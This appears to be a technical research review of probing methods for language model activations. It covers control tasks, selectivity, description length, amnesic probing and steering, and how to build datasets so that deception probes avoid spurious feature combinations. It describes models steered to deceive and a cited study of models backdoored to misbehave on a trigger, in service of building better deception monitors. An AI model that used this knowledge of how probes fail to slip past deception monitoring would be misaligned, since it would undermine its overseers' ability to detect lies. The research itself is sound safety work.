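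Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can do this. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and newspaper sentences with 45 different tags. Their control task has three steps:

1. Draw a random tag for each distinct word, keeping each tag about as common as it is in the real data.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, in both the training and the test sentences.
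3. Train the same kind of probe on the random tags and measure its accuracy on the test sentences.

The table compares linear probes with multilayer ones, which have a layer of neurons between the activation and the output.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
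| Multilayer, 1,000 neurons, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| Multilayer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All five probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the large multilayer probes also learn random ones very well. Their accuracy on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

Even the linear probe got 71.2 percent of the random tags right, probably because it can detect which word is at each position. Cover's theorem can't explain this accuracy, because the training set had about 950,000 words and the activations only 1,024 dimensions. The condition "this word was assigned tag 7" is the OR of the features for all the words assigned tag 7. Since only one word can occupy a position, this OR is a plain sum of word features, which a linear probe can compute. So the control task is an arbitrary Boolean combination, though an unusually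 easy one.

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways to restrict the probes. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs or neurons during training, was the most popular method at the time, but it did not reliably improve selectivity. Stopping training early had little effect on tagging. Narrower layers, a penalty on large weights and fewer training sentences helped, but only at some settings. Limiting the number of dimensions is not an option for a linear deception probe, because it gives a yes-or-no answer and so already uses a single direction.

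They also found that the multilayer probe often tagged the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. They suspect that the probe detected "proper noun" and "ends in *s*" separately and combined them. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Keeping a probe linear therefore limits the combinations it can build, but the probe can still use combinations that the model has already built.

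Selectivity can also change the comparison between networks. A linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6 on an untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer, and Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising words. Accuracy alone would have suggested that training added almost nothing, because the probe scored 96.3 percent on the untrained network and 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer.

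### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between a probe that reads a property and one that learns the task. They define the aim of probing as estimating how much information an activation R contains about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the activation. A probe's errors give an upper limit on H(T | R), so a more accurate probe gives a better estimate of the information. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

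Pimentel and colleagues also objected to the control task itself. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The ideal solution is therefore a lookup table, which is very unlike real grammar. Selectivity also penalises memorisation, and they point out that people have to memorise words to learn a language.

Their alternative is to compare the activations with a simpler description of the same word, such as a fixed vector that ignores the rest of the sentence. For English parts of speech, the activations of the model BERT gave only 0.16 bits more information than such a vector, out of 3.61 bits of uncertainty. In six of the 11 languages they tested, BERT did no better than the fixed vector.

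However, the amount of information in an activation is a poor guide to what a linear probe can read from it. If a and b can both be recovered exactly from the activation, it contains complete information about all 16 functions of the two, including an XOR that no linear probe can read. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. They prove that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence, and suggest that future work study how easily a probe can extract it.

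### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed one such measure. Imagine that two people both have the activations, but only one of them has the labels and must send them to the other using as few bits as possible. One of their methods works like this:

1. Send the labels for the first 0.1 percent of the data without a probe. With 45 tags, each label costs about 5.5 bits.
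2. Both people train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Use the probe's predictions to send the next portion. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 but only about 0.015 bits for p = 0.99.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the labels have been sent.

The total is called the description length. It is short if the probe becomes accurate after only a few examples. Voita and Titov applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two layers of 1,000 neurons:

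| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

Sending all the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so its selectivity is negative, but the random tags still take 75 percent more bits. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order at this layer for eight of ten probe designs, while ranking them by description length never did.

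Description length is a better measure than selectivity of how hard a property is for a probe to learn. But it depends only on the labels, the activations and the kind of probe, so it can't distinguish two properties that have the same label on every example. A researcher might still be able to predict which property a probe would learn from such data by measuring the description length of "deceptive" and of "deceptive XOR role-play" on a dataset that contains all four combinations of deception and role-play. The probe would probably learn the property with the shorter description, because it needs fewer examples to learn that one.

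### Does the probe really learn the control task by itself?

Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe could learn the random tags, because the language model had never seen them. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found evidence against this. In place of a separate classifier, they trained a short series of vectors to put in front of the text, so that the model GPT-2 would itself produce the right tag. They compared this method with ordinary probes on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

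| Probe | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Untrained, real tags | Untrained, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Multilayer | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

On the trained model, prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, which suggests that it learned the most by itself. But on the untrained model, it barely beat always guessing the most common tag (12.6 percent for the real tags and 6.6 percent for the random ones), which suggests that it learned the least by itself. All three methods also did worse on the random tags when the network was untrained. If the probe alone learned the random tags, the network's training shouldn't matter this much.

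The likely reason is that a random tag depends on the word, and training makes word identity easier to read from some networks' activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found that selectivity on two tasks about sentence structure was negative throughout the training of two Pythia models. It gives the same reason, that a probe could read a word's identity more easily than its place in the sentence. The real probes still improved during training. On some other tasks, the control probe did so badly on new words that its score was below zero, which made selectivity higher than the real probe's score.

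Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe's ability to memorise and how easily it can read whatever determines the control labels. Low selectivity doesn't show that the model fails to represent the real property.

A control task can still catch errors. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes multilayer probes for an object's colour that included the right answer among their ten best guesses at least 82 percent of the time on all six models. Without the control, these probes would have seemed successful on every model, but the control probes did equally well or better (88 percent against 82 percent on one Llama model). The task had only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by listing the common answers and ignoring the activation.

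### High selectivity with the wrong combination

The unwanted combinations in deception probes are a different problem from memorisation, and random labels cannot reveal them. If the activations contain a real combination that predicts the label, it will also predict the label on new examples from the same source.

Barez and colleagues put control-task baselines first in their list of standards for probing research. They also write that high selectivity indicates the activations genuinely encode the target property. This claim is too strong, because high selectivity shows at most that the activations encode *some* property with the same labels as the target.

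A small example makes the difference clear. Suppose the XOR of deception and role-play is twice as salient as deception itself, and there is very little noise. As calculated earlier, a difference-of-means probe trained only on responses without role-play is then right on such responses but wrong on role-play. A second probe, trained on equal numbers of responses with and without role-play, gives the XOR no weight and is right in both settings. For the control task, give every response a label by tossing a coin, so that each control probe gets about half of the new labels right:

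| | Trained without role-play | Trained with and without role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new examples from the same source | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on random labels | 50% | 50% |
| Selectivity | 50 | 50 |
| Accuracy on role-play | 0% | 100% |

Both probes have the highest selectivity that a balanced yes-or-no task normally allows, but one of them reverses every verdict in role-play.

### XORs as control labels

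A control more relevant to feature combinations uses the XOR of two real features as the label. Marks's experiment was in effect such a control. His probe for has_alice XOR has_not was about as accurate as his probe for truth, so selectivity measured against it would be close to zero. But a truth probe trained on Alice's statements still worked on Bob's. Low selectivity against an XOR therefore indicates that a probe could learn unwanted combinations, but not that the truth probe has learned one.

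A flawed split between training and test data can push a control score below chance, as with some probes on Marks's shuffled network, which inflates selectivity. One reader of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* suggested drawing both sets at random from the full dataset with replacement, which allows some overlap but removes the bias against the test labels. Another option is to keep each statement and its negation on the same side of the split.

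The most relevant XOR combines the target with a nuisance feature, such as deception with role-play. If no linear probe can decode this XOR, even with plenty of data, a deception probe trained without role-play is unlikely to reverse when role-play begins. The probe could still give false alarms if role-play increases every score. A developer needs honest and deceptive examples both with and without role-play to run this control, but could instead add those examples to the training data.

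### Labels that depend on position

Other controls test whether a probe depends on a particular nuisance feature. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used two such controls in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They recorded a model's activations as it reasoned step by step in writing, then copied single activations into a second run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labeled an activation "recovering" if the model then gave the right answer, and trained linear probes to predict this label.

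Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore succeed by estimating how far into the reasoning an activation comes from. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained control probes on two sets of modified labels. One gives every activation at the same position the same random label. The other keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the activations at each position, so each position has the same success rate as before. These are the average AUROCs over 25 tasks:

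| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The scores of about 0.6 show that a linear probe can partly read the position. The bottom-row scores are more useful because they show that knowing the position helps very little with the real task. For models that track a running state, *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a similar control that swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs. For parity, the control probes scored between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997.

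This rules out position alone, but not a combination of position with something else, such as "early in the reasoning XOR contains a number". Shuffling the labels within a position also breaks their link with the number, so the control probe can't use the combination, and the real probe's advantage looks genuine even if it comes from the combination.

### Labels that depend on the prompt template

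The same two controls would suit deception datasets, where researchers often generate many examples from a few prompt templates. Giving each template a random label tests whether a probe can recognise the templates. With 16 templates, there are 12,870 ways to split them evenly between the two labels, so a researcher can average over several random splits. Good performance would not be surprising, since the label is an OR of templates and each example has only one.

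We can test how much the template helps with the real task by shuffling the real labels within each template, separately in the training and test sets. If every template has only honest or only deceptive examples, shuffling changes nothing, so the control task is identical to the real one and selectivity is zero. This control would have flagged the first version of von Klinski and colleagues' dataset, in which the system prompt alone predicted every label.

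But it would not flag a nuisance feature that never varies. Suppose a deception probe is perfect on new examples from the same source, and a researcher shuffles the labels within two groups, responses with role-play and responses without:

| Role-play in the data | Accuracy on shuffled labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| In every deceptive example and no honest one | 100% | 0 |
| In no example | 50% | 50 |
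| In half of each class | 50% | 50 |

The control detects a perfect correlation between role-play and deception. But it gives the same result for data with no role-play as for balanced data, even though only the balanced data rule out the possibility that the probe is tracking the product of deception and role-play.

### Random networks and random directions

Some controls change the network or the probe and keep the labels the same. For example, Bao and colleagues compared truth probes on a trained network and on one with random weights. Their comparison gives good evidence that the probes used something the model had learned, but that may still be an unwanted combination of features.

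*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares random directions with probes trained to detect whether a model is being tested or used normally. The comparison used 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The trained probes had AUROCs of 0.7 or more, while random directions stayed close to 0.5 at every layer of six models.

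The average for random directions would be about 0.5 even if individual directions separated the two sets well, because a direction and its reverse are equally likely. But the individual scores also stayed close to 0.5, so an arbitrary direction does not separate the sets. The sets differ in much more than whether they are tests, including topic and style, and random directions can't show which difference the trained probe detects.

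This control would be most useful where many directions separate the classes. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. A probe built from yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues thought the two groups of activations were so far apart that many directions could separate them. If random directions often reach AUROCs near 0 or 1 on such a model, a high score is weak evidence that the probe's direction is related to danger or deception.

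## Does it matter whether the model uses what the probe reads?

A probe's accuracy doesn't depend on whether the model's later layers do anything with the information the probe reads. To find out whether they do, researchers change an activation partway through a run and see whether the output changes. Let u be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. There are two simple changes:

- **Removing the direction** replaces h with h − (u·h)u, so that every activation gets the same score from the probe.
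- **Adding the direction**, also called steering, replaces h with h + αu, where α sets the size and sign of the push.

The remaining layers then run as usual. If removing the direction changes the answer, the model was probably relying on something along it. If adding the direction changes the answer, the later layers respond to it. They may not do so in ordinary use, though, because adding the direction can produce activations that never occur with real text.

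### Information that a network keeps but does not need

Networks can retain information that is useless for their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. Another version had the same number of examples but mixed tenses.

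They then trained probes for tense on the networks' activations. For one type of network, the probe was 82.9 percent accurate when the network had been trained on mixed tenses and 82.8 percent accurate when it had been trained on the past tense alone. Probes for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural gave similar results.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were learned in an earlier training task. When the same type of network started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to 63.8 and 63.1 percent. That is still above chance (50 percent), and whether tense varied in training still made little difference.

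In a simpler experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* into a random half of the strings, in positions where it did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. Training does not push a network with spare capacity to delete irrelevant information.

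### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether the language model BERT uses what probes can read from it. Their method removes a property from the activations:

1. Train a linear probe for the property, such as part of speech.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses.
3. Repeat until a new probe is at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
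4. Let BERT predict words from what is left, and compare its accuracy with the result of removing equally many random directions.

Before any removal, BERT's word predictions were 94 percent accurate.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
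| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing the boundary information did not harm BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with importance for word prediction, although six properties are too few to rule out a real relationship. The random control is essential because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations ruins its predictions whatever those dimensions encode.

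The result for phrase boundaries is limited to a test in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3 percent. In that setting, removing phrase boundaries had the largest effect in the middle layers. A late layer can therefore still contain information that the model has finished using.

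Removing the target property may also remove other properties that correlate with it. Removal also leaves any nonlinear traces of the target, which later layers can sometimes use to make it linearly readable again.

Belinkov's 2021 review, *Probing Classifiers*, contrasts amnesic probing with a 2018 study by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for singular and plural subjects to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on tests of subject-verb agreement. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can identify features the model uses, while Elazar and colleagues concluded from amnesic probing that probes don't always do so. Both can be right, so researchers need to test each probe separately. Belinkov also cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues, in which properties with a shorter description length, meaning those a probe can extract more easily,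 were more likely to guide a model's predictions. Ease of extraction may therefore be a better sign than probe accuracy that a model uses a property.

### Splitting a truth probe into smaller parts

A probe's direction can mix things the model uses with things it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network, trained to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

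h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The directions dᵢ are the same for every text, and fᵢ is the strength of direction i in the current text, which is usually zero. Each direction is called an SAE feature. Unlike the yes-or-no features in earlier sections, an SAE feature has a strength and may not correspond to a property that a person would name. The probe's score splits in the same way, with feature i contributing fᵢ(w·dᵢ).

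In the experiment, Gemma 2 9B was instructed to answer deceptively when judging statements true or false. The study split Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction, which is a truth probe, not one trained to detect deception. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 SAE features in two ways, by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to a small change in its strength. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one. The researchers then removed sets of 16 features at layer 20:

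| Features removed | Answers that changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The third row shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses. But the features in the first row, chosen by combining the weights with how strongly each feature was active, changed both the score and the answers most. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 percent of answers, so at least part of what this probe reads affects behaviour. The difference between features high in both rankings and those high only in the probe's ranking was also smaller (12.2 against 8.5 percent) when the researchers chose features on half the data and tested them on the other half.

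The influential features may have little to do with deception. In one test on 800 statements, Gemma answered "True" 710 times before any features were removed. Removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 of these answers to "False" and four answers from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent, so Gemma followed the instruction to deceive more often than before. The features seem to make Gemma more likely to answer "True", which can be honest or deceptive depending on the statement.

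Tiwari and colleagues also tried the method on a deception probe for Qwen3 8B, using code that cheats on its tests. The SAE preserved only 26 percent of that probe's signal. So removing SAE features barely changed how the probe classified the original activations, and the experiment couldn't show which parts of the signal the model used.

### Steering a model towards or away from deception

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, steered Llama 3.1 70B. Some prompts instructed the model to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive to do so. Another language model scored the responses for deception from 0 to 100. On the prompts with only an incentive to leave something out, the average score was 49.7 without steering. Subtracting the direction for this kind of deception lowered the average to 14.0, and adding the direction raised it to 87.8.

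Among responses that originally contained a fabrication, subtracting a random direction made 35 percent honest on average, compared with 86 to 97 percent for the deception directions. Without this random control, the effect would have seemed more specific to the deception directions than it was.

The most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, but a probe at that token was poor at detecting uninstructed deception. Its AUROC was only 0.60, compared with 0.98 for a probe on the response.

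When steering along a direction does nothing, the model may not use that direction, or the steering method may be ineffective. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) recommends steering along the probe's own direction as the most direct test, but a failure doesn't show that steering is impossible. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), probes could detect different types of reasoning behaviour, but steering along a single probe direction changed none of the 726 examples of one type.

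*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) shows why such experiments need a positive control. The researchers first tried to push the model towards a different answer at the point where it answers. This should have worked, but it changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from their steering experiment.

In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), steering made some dishonest agents honest, but past a certain strength it made more outputs invalid, which reduced both honest and dishonest behaviour.

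### Does a detector need a feature that the model uses?

A detector only needs a reliable sign of deception, even if that sign doesn't cause the deception. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe that reads the token that ends the model's turn. The answer is already complete by then, so the activation at that token can't have influenced it, but this probe did better than the earlier ones on most of their tests.

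*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also distinguishes detection from control. Intervening along most domain-specific truth directions made a model favour correct answers more, while intervening along a general truth direction made it favour them less. The paper still concludes that general directions may be good enough for monitoring.

A probe may be more reliable in new settings if it reads features the model uses. If a model needs a feature to produce a lie, the feature should be present whenever the model lies in the same way. A feature combination that arises from interference between unrelated computations isn't needed for lying, so a new topic, a new prompt format or further training could remove its correlation with deception without changing how the model deceives.

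The main evidence comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly on five tasks. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits, so the answer is the AND of two comparisons. To find where the model represents variables like these, they looked for a small set of directions in its activations. Copying the values along those directions from one prompt to another had to change the second prompt's answer as expected.

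They trained probes on ordinary prompts, then tested them on prompts with changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as typing errors or lira signs instead of dollar signs. Averaged over the five tasks, the AUROCs were:

| What the probe reads | Ordinary prompts | Changed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Background features | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Features with a known causal role | 0.90 | 0.78 |

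The probes on causal features kept more of their accuracy than those on the last token. This advantage came from three of the five tasks, and the two kinds of probe scored almost the same on the other two. The best method overall also copied the causal features into other prompts and checked whether the model then gave the same answer. It ranked first in eight of the ten changed settings.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) found weaker support in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* They asked two models to judge their own programs and predicted which verdicts were right. When the programming language changed, an ordinary probe's score on Qwen3-Coder fell from 0.76 to 0.67, while the score of a probe on causal directions fell from 0.76 to 0.73. On gpt-oss-20b, the ordinary probe scored slightly higher than the causal one after the change (0.67 against 0.65). Causal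 directions gave no significant advantage on either model for predicting whether the program itself was correct. They call it an open question whether a causal role makes a direction generalise better.

Neither study involved deception or compared a combination that the model uses with one that it doesn't. Luikham's results are about deception and point slightly the other way. Directions from instructed deception were generally better for steering, but probes trained on instructed deception transferred worse. They had an AUROC of 0.92 on uninstructed deception, while probes trained on uninstructed deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. It is still reasonable to expect features that the model uses to be more reliable, but the evidence for deception probes is thin.

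### A used feature can still be the wrong one

A model trained to follow instructions almost certainly uses some representation of obedience. A probe that has learned obedience could therefore pass a removal or steering test without detecting honesty. Similarly, a model has to work out the prescribed answer to play the secret-bit game correctly, but *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that a probe that tracks this answer ranks the truth backwards with rivals.

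Campos and colleagues found a similar gap on gpt-oss-20b, where a few directions controlled the model's verdict on a program but barely indicated whether that verdict was right. At some layers, copying those directions from one program's activation to another's transferred the verdict more than 90 percent of the time. But a probe on the same directions scored only 0.52 to 0.58 at predicting whether the verdict was right after a change of programming language.

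To distinguish obedience from honesty, a researcher could steer the model on tasks where the two conflict, as in von Klinski and colleagues' test with sums in the wrong kind of brackets. Steering towards "honest" should make the correct sum more likely if the direction represents honesty, and the correct brackets more likely if it represents obedience.

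## Which training data and tests rule out unwanted combinations?

Training data can rule out an unwanted combination only if it includes examples where the combination and the target would give different labels. Adding more examples where they agree doesn't help. Before training a probe, a developer can list other properties that might explain the labels and count how often each one disagrees with "deceptive".

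For example, suppose half of the prompts tell a model to be honest, the other half tell it to deceive, and the model writes its own answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that "the instruction was to deceive" and "the model lied" then agree on this share of the examples:

½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

Here d₁ is the share of lies under the honest instruction, and d₂ is the share under the deceptive one. If d₁ is 5 percent and d₂ is 80 percent, the two properties agree on 87.5 percent of the examples. A probe can learn the difference only from the other 12.5 percent, so those examples are worth keeping even though the model didn't follow the instruction.

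### Sixteen cases instead of 256

Deception and seven nuisance features, each either present or absent, can combine in 2⁸ = 256 ways. If the training data include every combination (full crossing), "deceptive" is the only function of the eight features that fits all the labels. But the developer then needs both honest and deceptive responses for each of the 128 combinations of nuisance features.

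Engineers face the same problem when they test many factors at once. According to ReliaWiki's *Two Level Fractional Factorial Designs*, a full experiment on eight factors with two levels each has 256 cases, which cover 8 single factors, 28 pairs and 219 larger combinations. If the larger combinations don't matter, a well-chosen fraction of those cases is enough to test the single factors and pairs.

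Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, describes an experiment on the stability of a product that covered four factors in eight runs instead of 16. The same design works for a label and three nuisance features:

| Role-play | Negation | Long conversation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | honest |
| yes | no | no | deceptive |
| no | yes | no | deceptive |
| no | no | yes | deceptive |
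| yes | yes | no | honest |
| yes | no | yes | honest |
| no | yes | yes | honest |
| yes | yes | yes | deceptive |

Each row stands for many texts. Knowing one or two of the nuisance features doesn't help predict the label. For instance, one of the two rows with both role-play and negation is honest and the other is deceptive. But the response is deceptive exactly when an odd number of the three features are present, so the XOR of all three fits every label.

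This table is an orthogonal array of strength 3, which means that any three columns contain all eight combinations equally often. With seven nuisance features, 16 rows are enough for strength 3. To build them, take all 16 combinations of features 1 to 4 and fill in the rest:

- Feature 5 is the XOR of features 1, 2 and 3.
- Feature 6 is the XOR of features 1, 2 and 4.
- Feature 7 is the XOR of features 1, 3 and 4.
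- The label is the XOR of features 2, 3 and 4.

The label is now uncorrelated with every nuisance feature and with the XOR of any two of them. It is also uncorrelated with the XOR of itself and one, two or three nuisance features. But it is identical to seven of the 35 XORs of three nuisance features, including the one in the last rule. Stat-Ease's software guide *Randomized Factorial Designs* recommends caution with such designs because a single factor may be impossible to distinguish from a combination of three others.

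A probe developer can do better with the same number of cases, because only the label has to be distinguishable from everything else. It doesn't matter if the nuisance features are confounded with one another. The developer can choose eight settings of the seven nuisance features, with every pair of features balanced, and collect both honest and deceptive responses in each setting. No function of the nuisance features alone can then predict the label. The smallest combinations that still fit all the labels involve deception and three nuisance features:

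| Design | Cases | Smallest combinations that still fit every label |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 3 | 16 | 7 of the 35 XORs of three nuisance features |
| 8 settings, both labels in each | 16 | 7 of the 35 XORs of deception with three nuisance features |
| 16 settings, both labels in each | 32 | 7 of the 35 XORs of deception with four nuisance features |
| Full crossing | 256 | None |

Sixteen cases still leave 2²⁴⁰ functions that fit every label, so a small design works only if the unwanted ones aren't salient in the model. This is a reasonable assumption, given the earlier evidence that XORs of many features are fainter than XORs of two. The main exception would be a larger combination that would be useful for the model to compute. A developer who suspects one can assign the features to the columns so that this combination is not among the seven.

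### Training on one value and testing on the other

A developer can find out which nuisance features need crossing by training a probe on data where a feature has one value and testing it on data where the feature has the other. If a probe trained on data without role-play works equally well on data with role-play, the XOR of deception and role-play can't be very salient.

The test comes from neuroscience, where researchers call the result cross-condition generalisation performance. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024) explain it with coloured shapes in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*. In their example, they train a decoder to tell circles from triangles using only red shapes, then test it on blue ones.

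Their own data show that the test is stricter than ordinary decoding. Two monkeys saw a cue that told them either to choose the same target as on the previous trial ("stay") or to choose a different one ("switch"). The eight task conditions can be divided into two equal groups in 35 ways. In the first monkey, decoders could read almost all of these splits while the cue was visible, but far fewer generalised across conditions. The rule could be decoded, but its decoder did no better than chance under new conditions. In the second monkey, the rule generalised better than any other split, although the two monkeys were equally accurate at the task.

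Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derived a formula for a difference-of-means probe's error in the new condition:

error ≈ Φ(−cD/2σ)

Here D is the distance between the two class averages in the new condition, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and c is the cosine of the angle between the target's directions in the two conditions. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If D/(2σ) is 3 and c is 0.6, the error is Φ(−1.8), or 3.6 percent. In this model, c depends only on how salient the XOR is relative to the target, through the same factor as in the earlier calculation for a nuisance feature that flips.

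The formula assumes a threshold halfway between the two classes in the new condition. A developer without deceptive examples from that condition can't place the threshold correctly, so it's best to also report the false positive rate at the old threshold.

Yang and colleagues also found that removing the nonlinear functions from the calculation made probes generalise better in the language model Gemma 4. This fits their proof that these functions make a concept's direction vary more between conditions.

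*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* applies the neuroscientists' test to Llama and Qwen models. The models had to learn which of two responses earned a reward for each of four nonsense words, and occasionally all the correct responses reversed. In sessions where the models inferred the full reversal from a single error, their representations were more consistent across conditions. Further training on such sequences raised cross-condition generalisation by about 13 percent. The study did not involve deception, but the same measurements would work on honest and deceptive responses.

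The strength-3 design is a poor source of data for these tests. When one nuisance feature is held constant, eight cases remain, and in those cases the label matches, up to sign, three different XORs of two other nuisance features. All three relationships reverse when the constant feature changes, so a probe that had learned one of these XORs would fail the test even if the XOR of deception and the changed feature were only weakly represented.

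### Which test catches which combination?

Another kind of test sets the target against a nuisance feature, as in the three confounder tests by von Klinski and colleagues. For role-play, an opposed test would compare deceptive responses without role-play and honest responses with it. The next table gives the AUROC of a probe that reads exactly one function:

| What the probe reads | No role-play | All role-play | Opposed |
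|---|---|---|---|
| deceptive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| role-play | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| deceptive AND role-play | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| deceptive OR role-play | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| deceptive AND NOT role-play | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| deceptive XOR role-play | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Every row is different, so the three tests together can identify the function, but no single test can. For example, a probe for "deceptive AND NOT role-play" passes the opposed test, and a probe for the XOR passes the test without role-play. Real probes usually read a mixture and get intermediate scores, but a score near 0 is still informative.

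Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) propose a related measure, the spuriousness score, in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. It compares a classifier's accuracy on the cases where the usual correlation does not hold with the accuracy of a "clean" classifier that ignores the nuisance feature. If the two accuracies are 60 and 90 percent, the score is 1 − 60/90, or about 0.33.

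The clean classifier, which serves as the baseline, is trained on data in which the nuisance feature is constant. This removes the correlation, but it also lets a probe learn the XOR of the target and the nuisance feature. A baseline that learned the XOR would do badly on the difficult cases and make other classifiers look better than they are. Training the baseline on crossed data avoids this problem.

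All these comparisons should use one frozen probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compares 12 pairs of instructions that made a model deceive its rivals about equally often. The median AUROC difference within a pair was 0.335 when the probe was retrained for each instruction, and 0.025 with a frozen probe, over the ten pairs with scores available. A retrained probe can still test whether the information is readable at all, so the paper recommends reporting both results.

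### Erasing a nuisance feature

A probe trained on balanced data can still react to role-play if the directions for role-play and deception overlap. Concept erasure is meant to prevent this by removing the role-play feature from the activations before training the probe.

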